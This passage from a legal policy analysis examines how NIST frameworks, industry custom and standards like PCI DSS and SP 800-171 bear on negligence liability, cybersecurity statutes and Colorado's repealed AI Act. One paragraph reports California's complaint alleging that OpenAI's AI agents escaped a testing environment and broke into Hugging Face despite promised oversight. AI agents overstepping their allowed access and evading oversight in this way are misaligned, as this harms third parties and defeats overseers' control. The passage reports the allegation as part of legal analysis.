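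California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, allows evidence of industry practice for some purposes but not others. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), a case about a pickup truck sold without electronic stability control as standard equipment, the state's Supreme Court held that jurors may hear such evidence if it helps them weigh the design's risks and benefits, but that a manufacturer may not use it to show that it was careful.

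Under section 4 of the American Law Institute's later restatement on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Compliance counts in the maker's favor but does not settle whether the product is defective. NIST's AI guidance is neither a statute nor a regulation, so a plaintiff could not use this section to prove a defect merely by showing that a product departed from the guidance. Even when judges admit it as evidence, guidance on how to run a company may prove little about whether a particular model is safe.

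### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, usually for malice or conscious disregard of a known danger rather than ordinary carelessness. A company that followed recognized standards can argue that it acted in good faith. Fryc finds that courts have generally looked favorably on this argument, with exceptions for companies that knew following the standards was not enough.

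One exception is *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler Corp.* (2008), about a minivan whose front seat collapsed backward in a collision and killed a baby. The Tennessee Supreme Court allowed punitive damages even though the company had followed industry standards, because it knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned buyers. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), a Georgia appeals court took a similar view of a manufacturer that had resisted safer designs for economic reasons. On punitive damages, internal warnings therefore hurt a defendant more than any gap in its compliance records. Some statutes now offer firmer protection, as Texas's does for companies that follow a NIST framework.

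### Does ignoring NIST breach a duty?

Some writers think NIST's guidance already binds developers indirectly. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not only by common practice. Fryc goes further, writing that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. But the decisions he cites for the role of industry standards involve schools, cruise ships, scaffolds, cars and tires, and none applies the AI RMF.

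Kierans and colleagues rely on the tugboat case, which supports only half of their argument. Under that case, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors ignore NIST too, but the case doesn't require a developer to do what NIST recommends. Hand asked what a radio receiver cost and what it would have prevented, not whether the tugs had followed anyone's guidelines. A plaintiff who relies on a NIST recommendation must likewise show what following it would have cost and what harm it would have prevented.

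Developers can reply that NIST calls its guidance voluntary and expects organizations to adapt it. The argument that the guidance is voluntary is weak, since the playground guidelines in *Elledge* were voluntary too. The argument about adaptation is much stronger, because a company that leaves out an entry of the AI RMF may be using the framework as NIST intended. Kierans and colleagues want the next edition to include detailed templates and to require companies to document how they trade off risks, which would give a jury more to compare a developer's conduct with.

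The reply is weaker for a company that did nothing. A developer could defend an unusual test for weapons misuse, or a reasoned decision that its model was too weak to need one. But if it had neither made the testing plan that the Generative AI Profile suggests nor recorded its reasons for not making one, an expert could tell the jury that it had ignored a published warning and a feasible precaution. NIST's guidance is more useful for proving that a company neglected a risk than for proving that it chose the wrong method.

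### What AI plaintiffs have pleaded

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have so far drawn more on the company's own documents than on NIST's. The clearest example is the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, which includes claims for negligence, gross negligence, design defect and failure to warn users. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT unsafely and tested it inadequately. The negligence and defect counts cite no NIST document or industry custom.

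Florida's lawyers focus on what OpenAI knew and had promised. They allege that the company moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months. They also say that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, required specialists and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. In the gross negligence count, they accuse OpenAI of ignoring precautions its own scientists had urged.

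The state reuses some of this in its design defect claim, which lists heeding those scientists and keeping the safety research teams among the "reasonably feasible alternative designs". This fits poorly, because a research team is not a feature of a chatbot. A court that separates a product from its maker's conduct as strictly as the lead opinion in *Sullivan* does would probably treat the allegation as negligence.

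Private plaintiffs also point to OpenAI's own rules. In Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026), a San Francisco resident alleges that OpenAI's nonprofit parent was responsible for the organization's risk-management framework and its "Model Specifications", the published policies on how its models should behave. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), from Florida, has a similar passage that adds "safety standards". These passages help connect the parent to the product and identify texts against which a jury could measure the company. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii writes that he wants the company to adhere to safety standards it has "publicly endorsed".

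A jury can judge other claims without consulting a written standard. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin accuse OpenAI of collecting extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate them. They also allege that the company failed to warn users about psychological dependency.

A company's own policy has advantages for a plaintiff, because the company can't claim that it had never heard of the policy or that the policy was written for a different industry. A knowing breach may also support punitive damages. But courts generally treat internal rules as evidence rather than as the standard of care itself, partly because a company that sets itself strict rules should not be worse off than one that sets none. If juries gave these policies too much weight, developers would have a reason to publish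 vaguer ones.

California sued OpenAI under other legal theories, unfair competition and public nuisance. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attorney general contrasts OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with its alleged failure to notice that agents had escaped the testing environment. NIST's incident practices for such agents would be of limited use in judging that conduct, because NIST and the two security agencies issued them in October, three months after the attack.

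Courts have said more about whether chatbots are products than about which standards apply to them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her 14-year-old son's death after his conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling let the main claims proceed but did not depend on NIST guidance or industry practice. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider what a careful chatbot developer would have done.

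### Brightmoor before a jury

Suppose Brightmoor releases its model without the biological-weapons test that three of its five comparable competitors run. A customer uses the model to make a pathogen, and a survivor sues Brightmoor for negligence.

Brightmoor first argues that it had no duty to protect strangers from a customer's crime. The survivor answers that the crime was foreseeable because the Generative AI Profile warned of it. Brightmoor can cite the reassuring studies in the same document, but those studies examined models that were older and less powerful than Brightmoor's.

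If the judge lets the case go ahead, the survivor's best evidence on the standard of care is that three competitors run the test. Hand found the tug owners negligent even though only one line had equipped its tugs with radios. Brightmoor can call witnesses from the two companies that skip the test, and its scientists can testify that another method works better. NIST's final framework helps the survivor less, because it recommends testing without naming a test. The draft on misuse may be more specific, and the judge could admit it as evidence of what experts were then advising, but Brightmoor will tell the jury that NIST had not finished it. A certificate under ISO's management standard would do little for Brightmoor, because the standard addresses a different problem.

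The outcome under Hand's formula is uncertain because experts could honestly disagree by a factor of ten about how much a test lowers the risk. Suppose the test costs $2 million and a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage. If running the test lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, and skipping it is negligent. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is only $1 million, which is less than the test costs.

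The survivor must also prove that the test would have made a difference. In the tugboat case, the master of the *Montrose* gave that evidence himself. Here the survivor must show that the test would have revealed the danger, perhaps by using results from the three competitors, and that Brightmoor would then have delayed the release or added safeguards. If Brightmoor promised in its own safety policy to hold back any model that failed, that promise might be evidence of what it would have done.

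A missing test is not enough for a design defect claim, because an untested model may be safe. The survivor would have to identify a flaw in the model, such as the lack of a filter that blocks requests about pathogens, and could use competitors' filters to show that a safer design was feasible. In California, Brightmoor could cite industry practice to explain how much less useful such a filter would make the model to legitimate biologists. Under the lead opinion in *Sullivan*, a Pennsylvania judge would exclude Brightmoor's evidence that it complied with industry standards.

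Punitive damages depend on why Brightmoor skipped the test. A memo in which its scientists explain why they preferred another method would help the company a great deal. If the scientists had asked for the competitors' test and an executive had overruled them to save time, complying with every NIST entry might not protect the company from punitive damages.

The jury will probably answer only whether Brightmoor was negligent and how much it owes. It won't explain whether the competitors' practices, the NIST draft or the scientists' testimony persuaded it, and another jury could decide the next case differently on the same evidence.

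## Cybersecurity law: two decades of pointing to NIST and private standards

In a negligence case, a jury decides after an accident how much weight to give a company's compliance with a framework. In cybersecurity, legislatures and agencies have tried since the 2000s to settle that question in advance by specifying in a statute or contract what a company gains by following a named standard or risks by ignoring it. Provisions from Ohio, Congress, Nevada and the Defense Department give such standards different effects, and in each case lawmakers or agencies have had to deal with revisions to the standards.

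### Ohio: a defense for following a listed framework

The Ohio Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims over data breaches, such as negligence claims. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company qualifies if it writes, maintains and follows a cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms to the current version" of a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its more detailed catalogs SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, as well as the ISO 27000 family of standards, which ISO sells. Hospitals, banks and other companies under certain federal security rules can rely on those rules instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only if the company also follows another framework on the list.

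A company may scale the program to its size, its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a dental practice doesn't need the same defenses as a bank.

Under Ohio's law, a company also has to conform to a framework's "final revision" within a year of its publication ("not later than one year after the publication date"), so drafts don't count. SB 1047's March text left unclear whether drafts counted and how quickly developers had to act on new guidance.

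The defense applies only to tort claims that a lack of reasonable security controls led to a data breach, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract. The company has to prove that it conformed, and both sides can argue over whether it did so "reasonably". LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* describes Ohio as the first state to reward good security practices rather than punish companies for departing from a particular framework. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later passed variants, and Texas's AI law now includes a defense based on a NIST framework.

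### Health privacy: a regulator that must consider

The U.S. federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to secure patient records. Under *Public Law 116-321* (2021), the Department of Health and Human Services "shall consider" whether a company under investigation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If the company did, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement.

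Recognized security practices can come from three sources: NIST's work under the section of its governing statute that led to the Cybersecurity Framework, a health industry program under a 2015 cybersecurity law, and other cybersecurity programs that agencies have developed or recognized through regulations. The company chooses among them, as long as its choice is consistent with HIPAA's security rule. The department may not increase a fine because a company followed none of them, so a hospital that ignores the practices loses only the chance of a smaller fine, though it must still obey the security rule.

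SB 1047's final text required developers to consider guidance, whereas Congress required the government to consider whether a company had followed guidance. Congress's approach gives the company a reason to follow the guidance and not just document that it considered it.

The statute does not specify which edition counts. NIST published version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so if only the current edition counted, the 12-month condition would have kept any hospital from qualifying through that framework until February 2025. The department can avoid that result by accepting the earlier edition, since it is only weighing the practices.

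### Nevada: a private standard with the force of law

Nevada went further in 2009. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security measures for data collector that accepts payment card* (2013), a business that accepts payment cards "shall comply with the current version" of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A council founded by five card companies writes that standard. The business must comply by the date the standard or the council sets, so the council decides both what the business must do and by when.

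Minnesota had earlier put only part of one subsection of the PCI standard into its law, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009). Nevada adopted the whole standard and protected businesses that complied from damages over a breach, unless they had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately.

A second note by the same lawyers, InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009), called the standard's constant revisions one of the biggest problems with the duty. At the end of March 2024, for example, the council retired version 3.2.1 and left version 4.0 in force, which changed the legal duty of Nevada's shops without a vote by the state's legislators. The section was still in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* (2025).

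A post on a security blog, *Nevada is first state to incorporate* (2010), objected that the legislature had handed its authority to private companies whose interests might not match the law's goals. The law changed less in practice than this suggests, because card networks already impose the standard on merchants by contract. Still, merchants can at least in theory negotiate those contracts, an option they don't have with the attorney general when the requirement is in a statute.

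### The Defense Department freezes its own clause

Military purchasing best illustrates fixed and moving references. Defense contractors handle much sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires them to protect it. A contractor's own network must meet the requirements of NIST SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", unless the contracting officer authorizes something else. A solicitation is the government's invitation to bid. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, including locking accounts after failed logins and keeping audit records.

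This reference ties each contract to the NIST revision in effect when its solicitation was issued. Suppose NIST publishes a new revision on May 14. A contractor that wins work from a May 10 solicitation follows the old revision for the life of that contract. If it also wins work from a May 20 solicitation, that contract requires the new revision, and the same network may have to satisfy both. A fixed reference to Revision 2 would have kept both contracts on that revision until the department rewrote the clause. A fully moving reference, like Nevada's, would have switched both contracts to the new revision.

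In spring 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, but the proposed rule for the department's planned contractor security program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), named Revision 2. Contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 for new contracts while maintaining Revision 2 for certification, as the compliance firm Summit 7 explained in *Crisis Averted*. On May 2 the department told its contracting officers to use a substitute clause that named Revision 2 and had no end date. NIST published the final Revision 3 on May 14, according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*.

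The department said it wanted a more deliberate transition. It had also objected to a draft of Revision 3, which left blanks called "organization-defined parameters", such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. NIST saw the blanks as flexibility. In comments quoted by the law firm Wiley in *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), the department answered that agencies would fill the same blank differently, and that its staff could not fill them all in for some 100,000 contracts a year. In April 2025 the department published its own values for the blanks, but it kept enforcing Revision 2.

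NIST's AI framework leaves much more undecided, because it has each organization set its own risk tolerance. A publisher writing for all kinds of organizations has good reason to leave such choices open, but a law that turns its guidance into a legal duty has to specify who makes them.

The department had overridden the standard before. In October 2015, it gave contractors up to nine months to meet the requirement for multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), according to Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Issues Targeted Class Deviation Updating Recently Adopted Cybersecurity DFARS Clauses* (2015). Both times it could act quickly because it sets the terms of its own contracts. A state legislature that dislikes a NIST revision may have to wait for its next session.

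A freeze lets the baseline get old. A July 2026 memo, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), still requires Revision 2, which NIST published in February 2020. (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.) The pause was supposed to be short and allow an orderly transition, but it has lasted more than two years. Not all of the standard's users are impatient for the change. Lockheed Martin, in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's "Just-in-Time" Class Deviation* (2024), told its suppliers that moving to the latest revision would be a significant undertaking for the industry.

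The freeze also created a mismatch between the contract clause and Ohio's law, which lists the current version of SP 800-171 and gave businesses a year, ending in May 2025, to adapt to Revision 3. An Ohio contractor that relies on SP 800-171 for its legal defense now needs Revision 3, while its military contracts call for Revision 2. It can meet both revisions or choose another framework from Ohio's list.

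| Provision | Effect of the standard | Edition that counts | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Defense to tort claims | Current final version | One year |
| Health privacy | Regulator must consider it | Not stated | Not stated, but practices must have been in place for 12 months |
| Nevada | Duty to comply | Current version | Set by the card council |
| Defense clause as written | Contractual duty | Version in effect at the solicitation | None for new contracts |
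| Defense clause since May 2024 | Contractual duty | Revision 2 | Not needed until the department changes the clause |

### Who may change the law

Legislators can read a fixed text before they vote to adopt it, but a moving reference also adopts future editions that do not exist yet. State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and state courts disagree about how much of that power a legislature gives away when it uses a moving reference.

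In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-protection association revised from time to time. The court said that if legislators wanted a rule from the code to be law, they should copy it into a bill and pass it.

Two later cases, in Pennsylvania and New Mexico, reached opposite results on nearly identical wording in workers' compensation laws. Both laws required doctors to rate injuries under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association, a private body. In Pennsylvania, a rating below 50 percent could limit how long a worker received benefits. The legislature had passed that rule when the fourth edition was current, but Mary Ann Protz's doctor used the sixth and rated her impairment at 10 percent. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal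 Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision because the legislature had given the association control over the formula without telling it what policy to follow or subjecting its revisions to any review. In 2018 the legislature passed a new law that named a particular printing of the sixth edition.

The New Mexico Supreme Court had upheld its state's version in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996). It reasoned that the guide had independent significance because the association wrote it for its own medical purposes, and that new editions kept the law in line with medicine.

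New Mexico's reasoning is a good answer to the fear that a publisher will rewrite its standard to manipulate the law, but a weaker answer to Pennsylvania's concern that no public official had to approve a change in people's rights. Nevada's card law looks fairly safe under New Mexico's test, because the card council wrote its standard for a worldwide payment system, but it looks vulnerable under Pennsylvania's. The council's founders also have a stake, since they benefit when merchants bear more of the cost of preventing fraud.

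NIST is a public agency with no such commercial interest, but a state that follows its revisions still hands power to officials whom the state's voters can't remove. Under the Washington law at issue in *State v. Dougall* (1977), a drug newly controlled by the federal government became controlled in the state after 30 days unless a state board objected. The Washington Supreme Court held that the state could not create crimes through the board's failure to object. Other courts have divided over similar drug laws. Some courts avoid the problem by reading an unclear reference to mean the edition that existed when the legislature passed the statute. This keeps the statute valid but may bind companies to an edition that nobody uses.

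California's courts have been more permissive. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a proposed ordinance that would have tied firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to average pay in the city and county of Los Angeles. Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its firefighters, and that protected Alhambra from arbitrary increases. The same reasoning applies only partly to SB 1047's March definition of covered guidance. Developers whose practices set the duty would have had their own reasons to keep those practices cheap, which would have protected competitors from excessive demands but would have done nothing to protect the public.

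The US Constitution also limits delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the rest of the industry. Under SB 1047, companies could also have imposed costs on competitors, although AI developers would not have voted on rules for their rivals. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helped calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. A law that has an agency approve a private body's revisions is therefore much easier to defend.

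The defense contract clause doesn't raise the problem of delegating lawmaking to a private body, because NIST is a federal agency. But Wiley doubted that the clause's "dynamic incorporation" was lawful. One likely reason is that federal rules on publishing regulations limit an incorporated document to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved and exclude later revisions. The question became moot, though unresolved, when the Defense Department specified Revision 2.

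Courts may also be more lenient when the standard is voluntary. An Ohio company can ignore every framework on the list without breaking the law. But the reference still affects the rights of people whose data is stolen, who may lose a claim because of what a private body wrote.

### How the clauses have worked

Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, no defendant appears to have won on the defense in a published decision. The defense may still be useful, since many data breach suits settle or fail early because the plaintiffs can't show an injury, and a company with a plausible defense may settle for less. But it is also expensive to prove, so a defendant with a simpler way to end the case will usually take it. A company has to show that it had a written program, that it followed the program and that the program matched the framework, and each of these points gives the plaintiff's lawyers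 a reason to ask for internal documents.

There also seems to be no study that isolates the law's effect on how many Ohio companies adopted a listed framework. Such a study would be difficult because insurers, large customers and federal regulators press companies to adopt the same frameworks.

The health regulator was using its provision by August 2021, asking companies about recognized practices in its inquiries and audits, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) warned that many companies already used the NIST framework but might not have documents showing that they used it throughout the organization. There appears to be no public case in which the regulator has announced a fine and said how much recognized practices reduced it, so a hospital deciding whether to spend money on the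 framework has to guess how much it would lower a fine.

There is more evidence on the defense clause, and it is less encouraging. Contractors had to implement SP 800-171 by the end of 2017. In a 2019 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined had not done so consistently, with basic failings such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. Self-assessment allowed large errors. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142, and according to the Justice Department it corrected the report only after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

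The department designed CMMC to replace much of this self-assessment with outside assessment, but in July 2026 it suspended the second phase, due to begin in November. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many companies out of defense work. Estimates put the cost to small businesses above $7 billion. The department is relying on self-assessments and government-led evaluations in the meantime.

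The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favor of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That majority is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors affected by the program. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that cybersecurity remained critical, especially with advanced AI threats, but that the program needed to be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported.

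Compliance with the binding duty was patchy because few people checked it, and serious checking cost so much that the government stopped it before it had fully begun. The duty probably improved security at some companies, but the audit and the MORSECORP case make it hard to infer good security from a contractor's signature.

### What carries over to AI

NIST will also revise the guidance that AI laws refer to, and Ohio's rule on final versions and its one-year period for adapting would both have helped developers under SB 1047. A year may be too long for AI, though, because a developer can release several models in that time. Someone also needs the power to suspend a bad revision quickly, as the Defense Department did.

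The cybersecurity standards are directly useful for protecting a model's weights from theft, which is one part of AI safety. Weights are computer files, so the controls that protect engineering drawings also protect them, but a laboratory that expects attacks by foreign intelligence services will need more than SP 800-171.

The comparison is much weaker for dangerous abilities in the model itself. An assessor can check whether a contractor uses multifactor authentication, which works much the same way at a shipyard as at a software company. Breaches are also common enough for insurers and investigators to learn which missing controls attackers exploit. AI developers have no comparable list of controls for weapons misuse, and nobody has a record of AI-enabled biological attacks that would show which tests would have prevented them.

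This changes what a legal defense protects. Suppose a state copied Ohio's statute for AI and listed NIST's final framework. Brightmoor, the invented developer that skipped the biological-weapons test three of its competitors run, could argue that it conformed because the framework calls for testing but does not name that test. NIST's more specific draft on misuse would not count until it was final, and Brightmoor would then have another year to conform. A survivor of an attack would lose a negligence suit that might have succeeded under *The T.J. Hooper*. If the state also copied Ohio's requirement that a program be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", the survivor could answer that Brightmoor had anticipated biological misuse and done too little about it, and the jury would again have to decide how much testing was enough.

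## Colorado's AI Act: a required NIST-style program, repealed before it took effect

In May 2024, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047, Colorado enacted the country's first broad state law on artificial intelligence and wrote NIST's AI RMF into it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

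The act distinguished developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, from deployers, which use high-risk ones. A bank that bought a loan-scoring tool was a deployer. The act required both to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation about their systems. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them, and let them appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

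The legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before anyone had enforced it. Its drafting still matters because, according to Fryc, pending bills on automated decisions, including Washington's and New York's, build on Colorado's original approach.

### The deployer's risk program

The act required a deployer's program to set out the principles, processes and people the deployer used to find, document and reduce risks of discrimination, and required the deployer to keep the program up to date. The program had to be "reasonable considering" an outside framework, the deployer's size and complexity, the kind of systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. Fryc describes this as mandating adherence, which is too strong, because the act did not require anyone to adopt the AI RMF. A deployer with no program would have broken the law, but one whose program departed from NIST's advice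 could have argued that the program was reasonable for a company like itself.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a program if they met certain conditions, including not having trained the system on their own data. They still owed the duty of reasonable care.

The act referred to frameworks in two places, in the program duty and in a defense for companies accused of a violation. The conditions differed:

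| Framework | For judging a program | For the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version of the AI RMF | Counts | Counts together with ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Counts | Counts together with the AI RMF |
| Another nationally or internationally recognized framework | Counts if substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, or stricter | Same condition |
| A framework the attorney general designates | Counts | Counts, and the attorney general must publicize it |

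Colorado's act referred to whichever edition of the AI RMF was current. It did not copy Ohio's one-year period for adapting or its rule that only final revisions count, so a new edition would have changed the benchmark on the day NIST published it. Under the program duty, a deployer could still have argued that taking a few months to adjust was reasonable, but the defense did not allow that flexibility.

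The act's wording could also have caused confusion about which NIST document it meant. Two months after the governor signed the act, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which has the same main title as the AI RMF and a later date. The Profile is a companion to the AI RMF rather than a new version, so a court would probably have excluded it, but a cautious company might have followed both.

### What earned the presumption

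The act also contained a rebuttable presumption that a company had used reasonable care. To qualify, a deployer had to comply with the whole section on deployers' duties, including the yearly assessments, notices and appeals, and with any further rules from the attorney general. Summaries often say that a company qualified by following NIST's AI RMF, but the framework was only one of the considerations for judging the program.

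The connection was even weaker for developers, because the section on their duties doesn't mention a framework. A developer could have carried out every entry in the AI RMF and still earned no presumption if it hadn't given deployers the required documents.

Read literally, the presumption was circular. To be presumed to have used reasonable care, a company had to comply with the whole section, including the duty of reasonable care itself. A court would probably have avoided this problem by requiring compliance only with the section's other duties.

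### The defense for companies that caught their own mistakes

To use the affirmative defense, a company had to follow a framework and also discover and cure the violation itself. It could do this through feedback it had encouraged from users or deployers, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red teaming, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail. The act again relied on NIST, adopting those last two terms as NIST defines or uses them. If a newspaper exposed the discrimination before the company noticed it, the company would have had trouble using the defense.

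To use the defense, the company also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The program duty joined NIST's framework and ISO's standard with "or", but the defense joined them with "and". This may have been a drafting error, but read literally, it required more of a company that used the two best-known documents than of one that used a single, less familiar framework of equivalent rigor. "Compliance" is also an awkward test for the AI RMF, which NIST says is not a checklist.

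A company had to demonstrate "to the attorney general" that it met these conditions, although the attorney general was also the official bringing the case. A court would presumably have made the final decision, but the phrase gave the attorney general unusual influence over the company's defense.

Unlike Ohio's cybersecurity defense, Colorado's presumption and defense applied only when the attorney general enforced the act. A rejected job applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the employer could not use the act's framework defense in that suit. This reduced the harm that an error in the list of frameworks could do to the people the act was meant to protect.

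### Who would have judged equivalence

The open category let companies use frameworks the act did not name, including ones written later. But a framework had to be "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than the requirements of this Part 17", which means the requirements of the act itself, not NIST's or ISO's text. The act required deployers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. No general framework requires reports to Colorado's attorney general, so on a strict reading none would have qualified. A more sensible reading would have compared only the parts on managing risk.

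In the program duty, the test may not have been limited to other frameworks. It came after a comma at the end of the list, and courts sometimes apply a condition in that position to every item before it. On that reading, a deployer would have had to show that the voluntary AI RMF was as stringent as a statute. The better argument is that the legislature did not mean this, because in the defense it put the test in a separate paragraph that covered only other frameworks.

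The act handled equivalence better for banks. It treated a bank as fully compliant if regulators already examined its use of AI under equivalent rules. At a minimum, those rules had to require the bank to audit its systems regularly for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination. A similar minimum for private frameworks would have given deployers specific requirements they could check for themselves.

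Without official recognition that a framework was equivalent, the deployer would have had to make that judgment first, at its own risk. The attorney general could adopt rules on the defense, including a process for recognizing other frameworks, and a court could review whether a framework was equivalent if a case reached it. The attorney general could also designate a framework, which would not have to pass the equivalence test. He appears not to have recognized or designated any framework before the repeal.

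Colorado's attorney general is elected and could have acted between legislative sessions, both advantages over relying only on NIST and ISO. But he could only add to the law's list of frameworks. The White House plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. If NIST had weakened the parts on bias, the attorney general could not have removed the new edition from the list. His best remedy would have been his separate power to make rules on what a program must contain.

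### A general framework and a duty about discrimination

Fairness is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, security and privacy. Under one entry in Measure, organizations are to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The act did not name SP 1270, NIST's 2022 publication on managing bias in AI, which is much closer to the act's subject.

Suppose a Denver employer with 400 staff uses a hiring tool built on Brightmoor's model. The act dealt only with discrimination, so Brightmoor's missing biological-weapons test is irrelevant here. The tool recommends interviews for 30 percent of male applicants and 21 percent of female applicants, so the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, which gives the employer good reason to investigate.

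An employer that follows the AI RMF would measure this gap, record it and decide whether it is within its risk tolerance. But discrimination law doesn't let an employer choose its own tolerance. The framework helps ensure that somebody runs the comparison, has the authority to act on it and repeats it next quarter. Whether the gap is lawful depends on factors such as whether the tool's criteria are related to the job. The employer needs a lawyer, and probably a statistician, to assess that.

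The program duty suited this division of labor, because the act defined the program's aim and used frameworks to judge the program. The defense suited it less well. Once an employer had found the gap through its own review and fixed it, the defense depended on whether the employer complied with two documents about AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with hiring.

### Montana and New York

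Montana's SB 212, which Fryc calls narrow, has less of this problem because it covers only critical infrastructure. The AI RMF's advice on safety and reliability is directly relevant to a system that helps run a power plant or a waterworks.

New York's S 1169 would be stricter than Colorado's act was. Fryc describes the bill as requiring both developers and deployers to have a risk management policy that "conforms with" the AI RMF or another standard the state attorney general designates. Because the bill has no open category for equivalent frameworks, a company would know which texts counted by reading the bill and the attorney general's list. But a company already certified under ISO/IEC 42001 would gain nothing under the bill from its certificate until the attorney general designated that standard.

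### The repeal

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that he also worried about innovation and competition, and that Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the act, expressed similar concerns. Many in the technology industry said the requirements would make companies avoid doing business in the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The act's supporters called its transparency and accountability standards reasonable in a press release on the site of Representative Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the act (Manny for Colorado, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence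 Consumer Protection Law*, 2024).

Legislators failed to agree on changes in their 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they agreed only to move the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). Polis then set up a working group that included lawmakers and staff from his office and the attorney general's, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On March 17, 2026, the group published its proposal, which removed the references to external standards, as Fryc notes.

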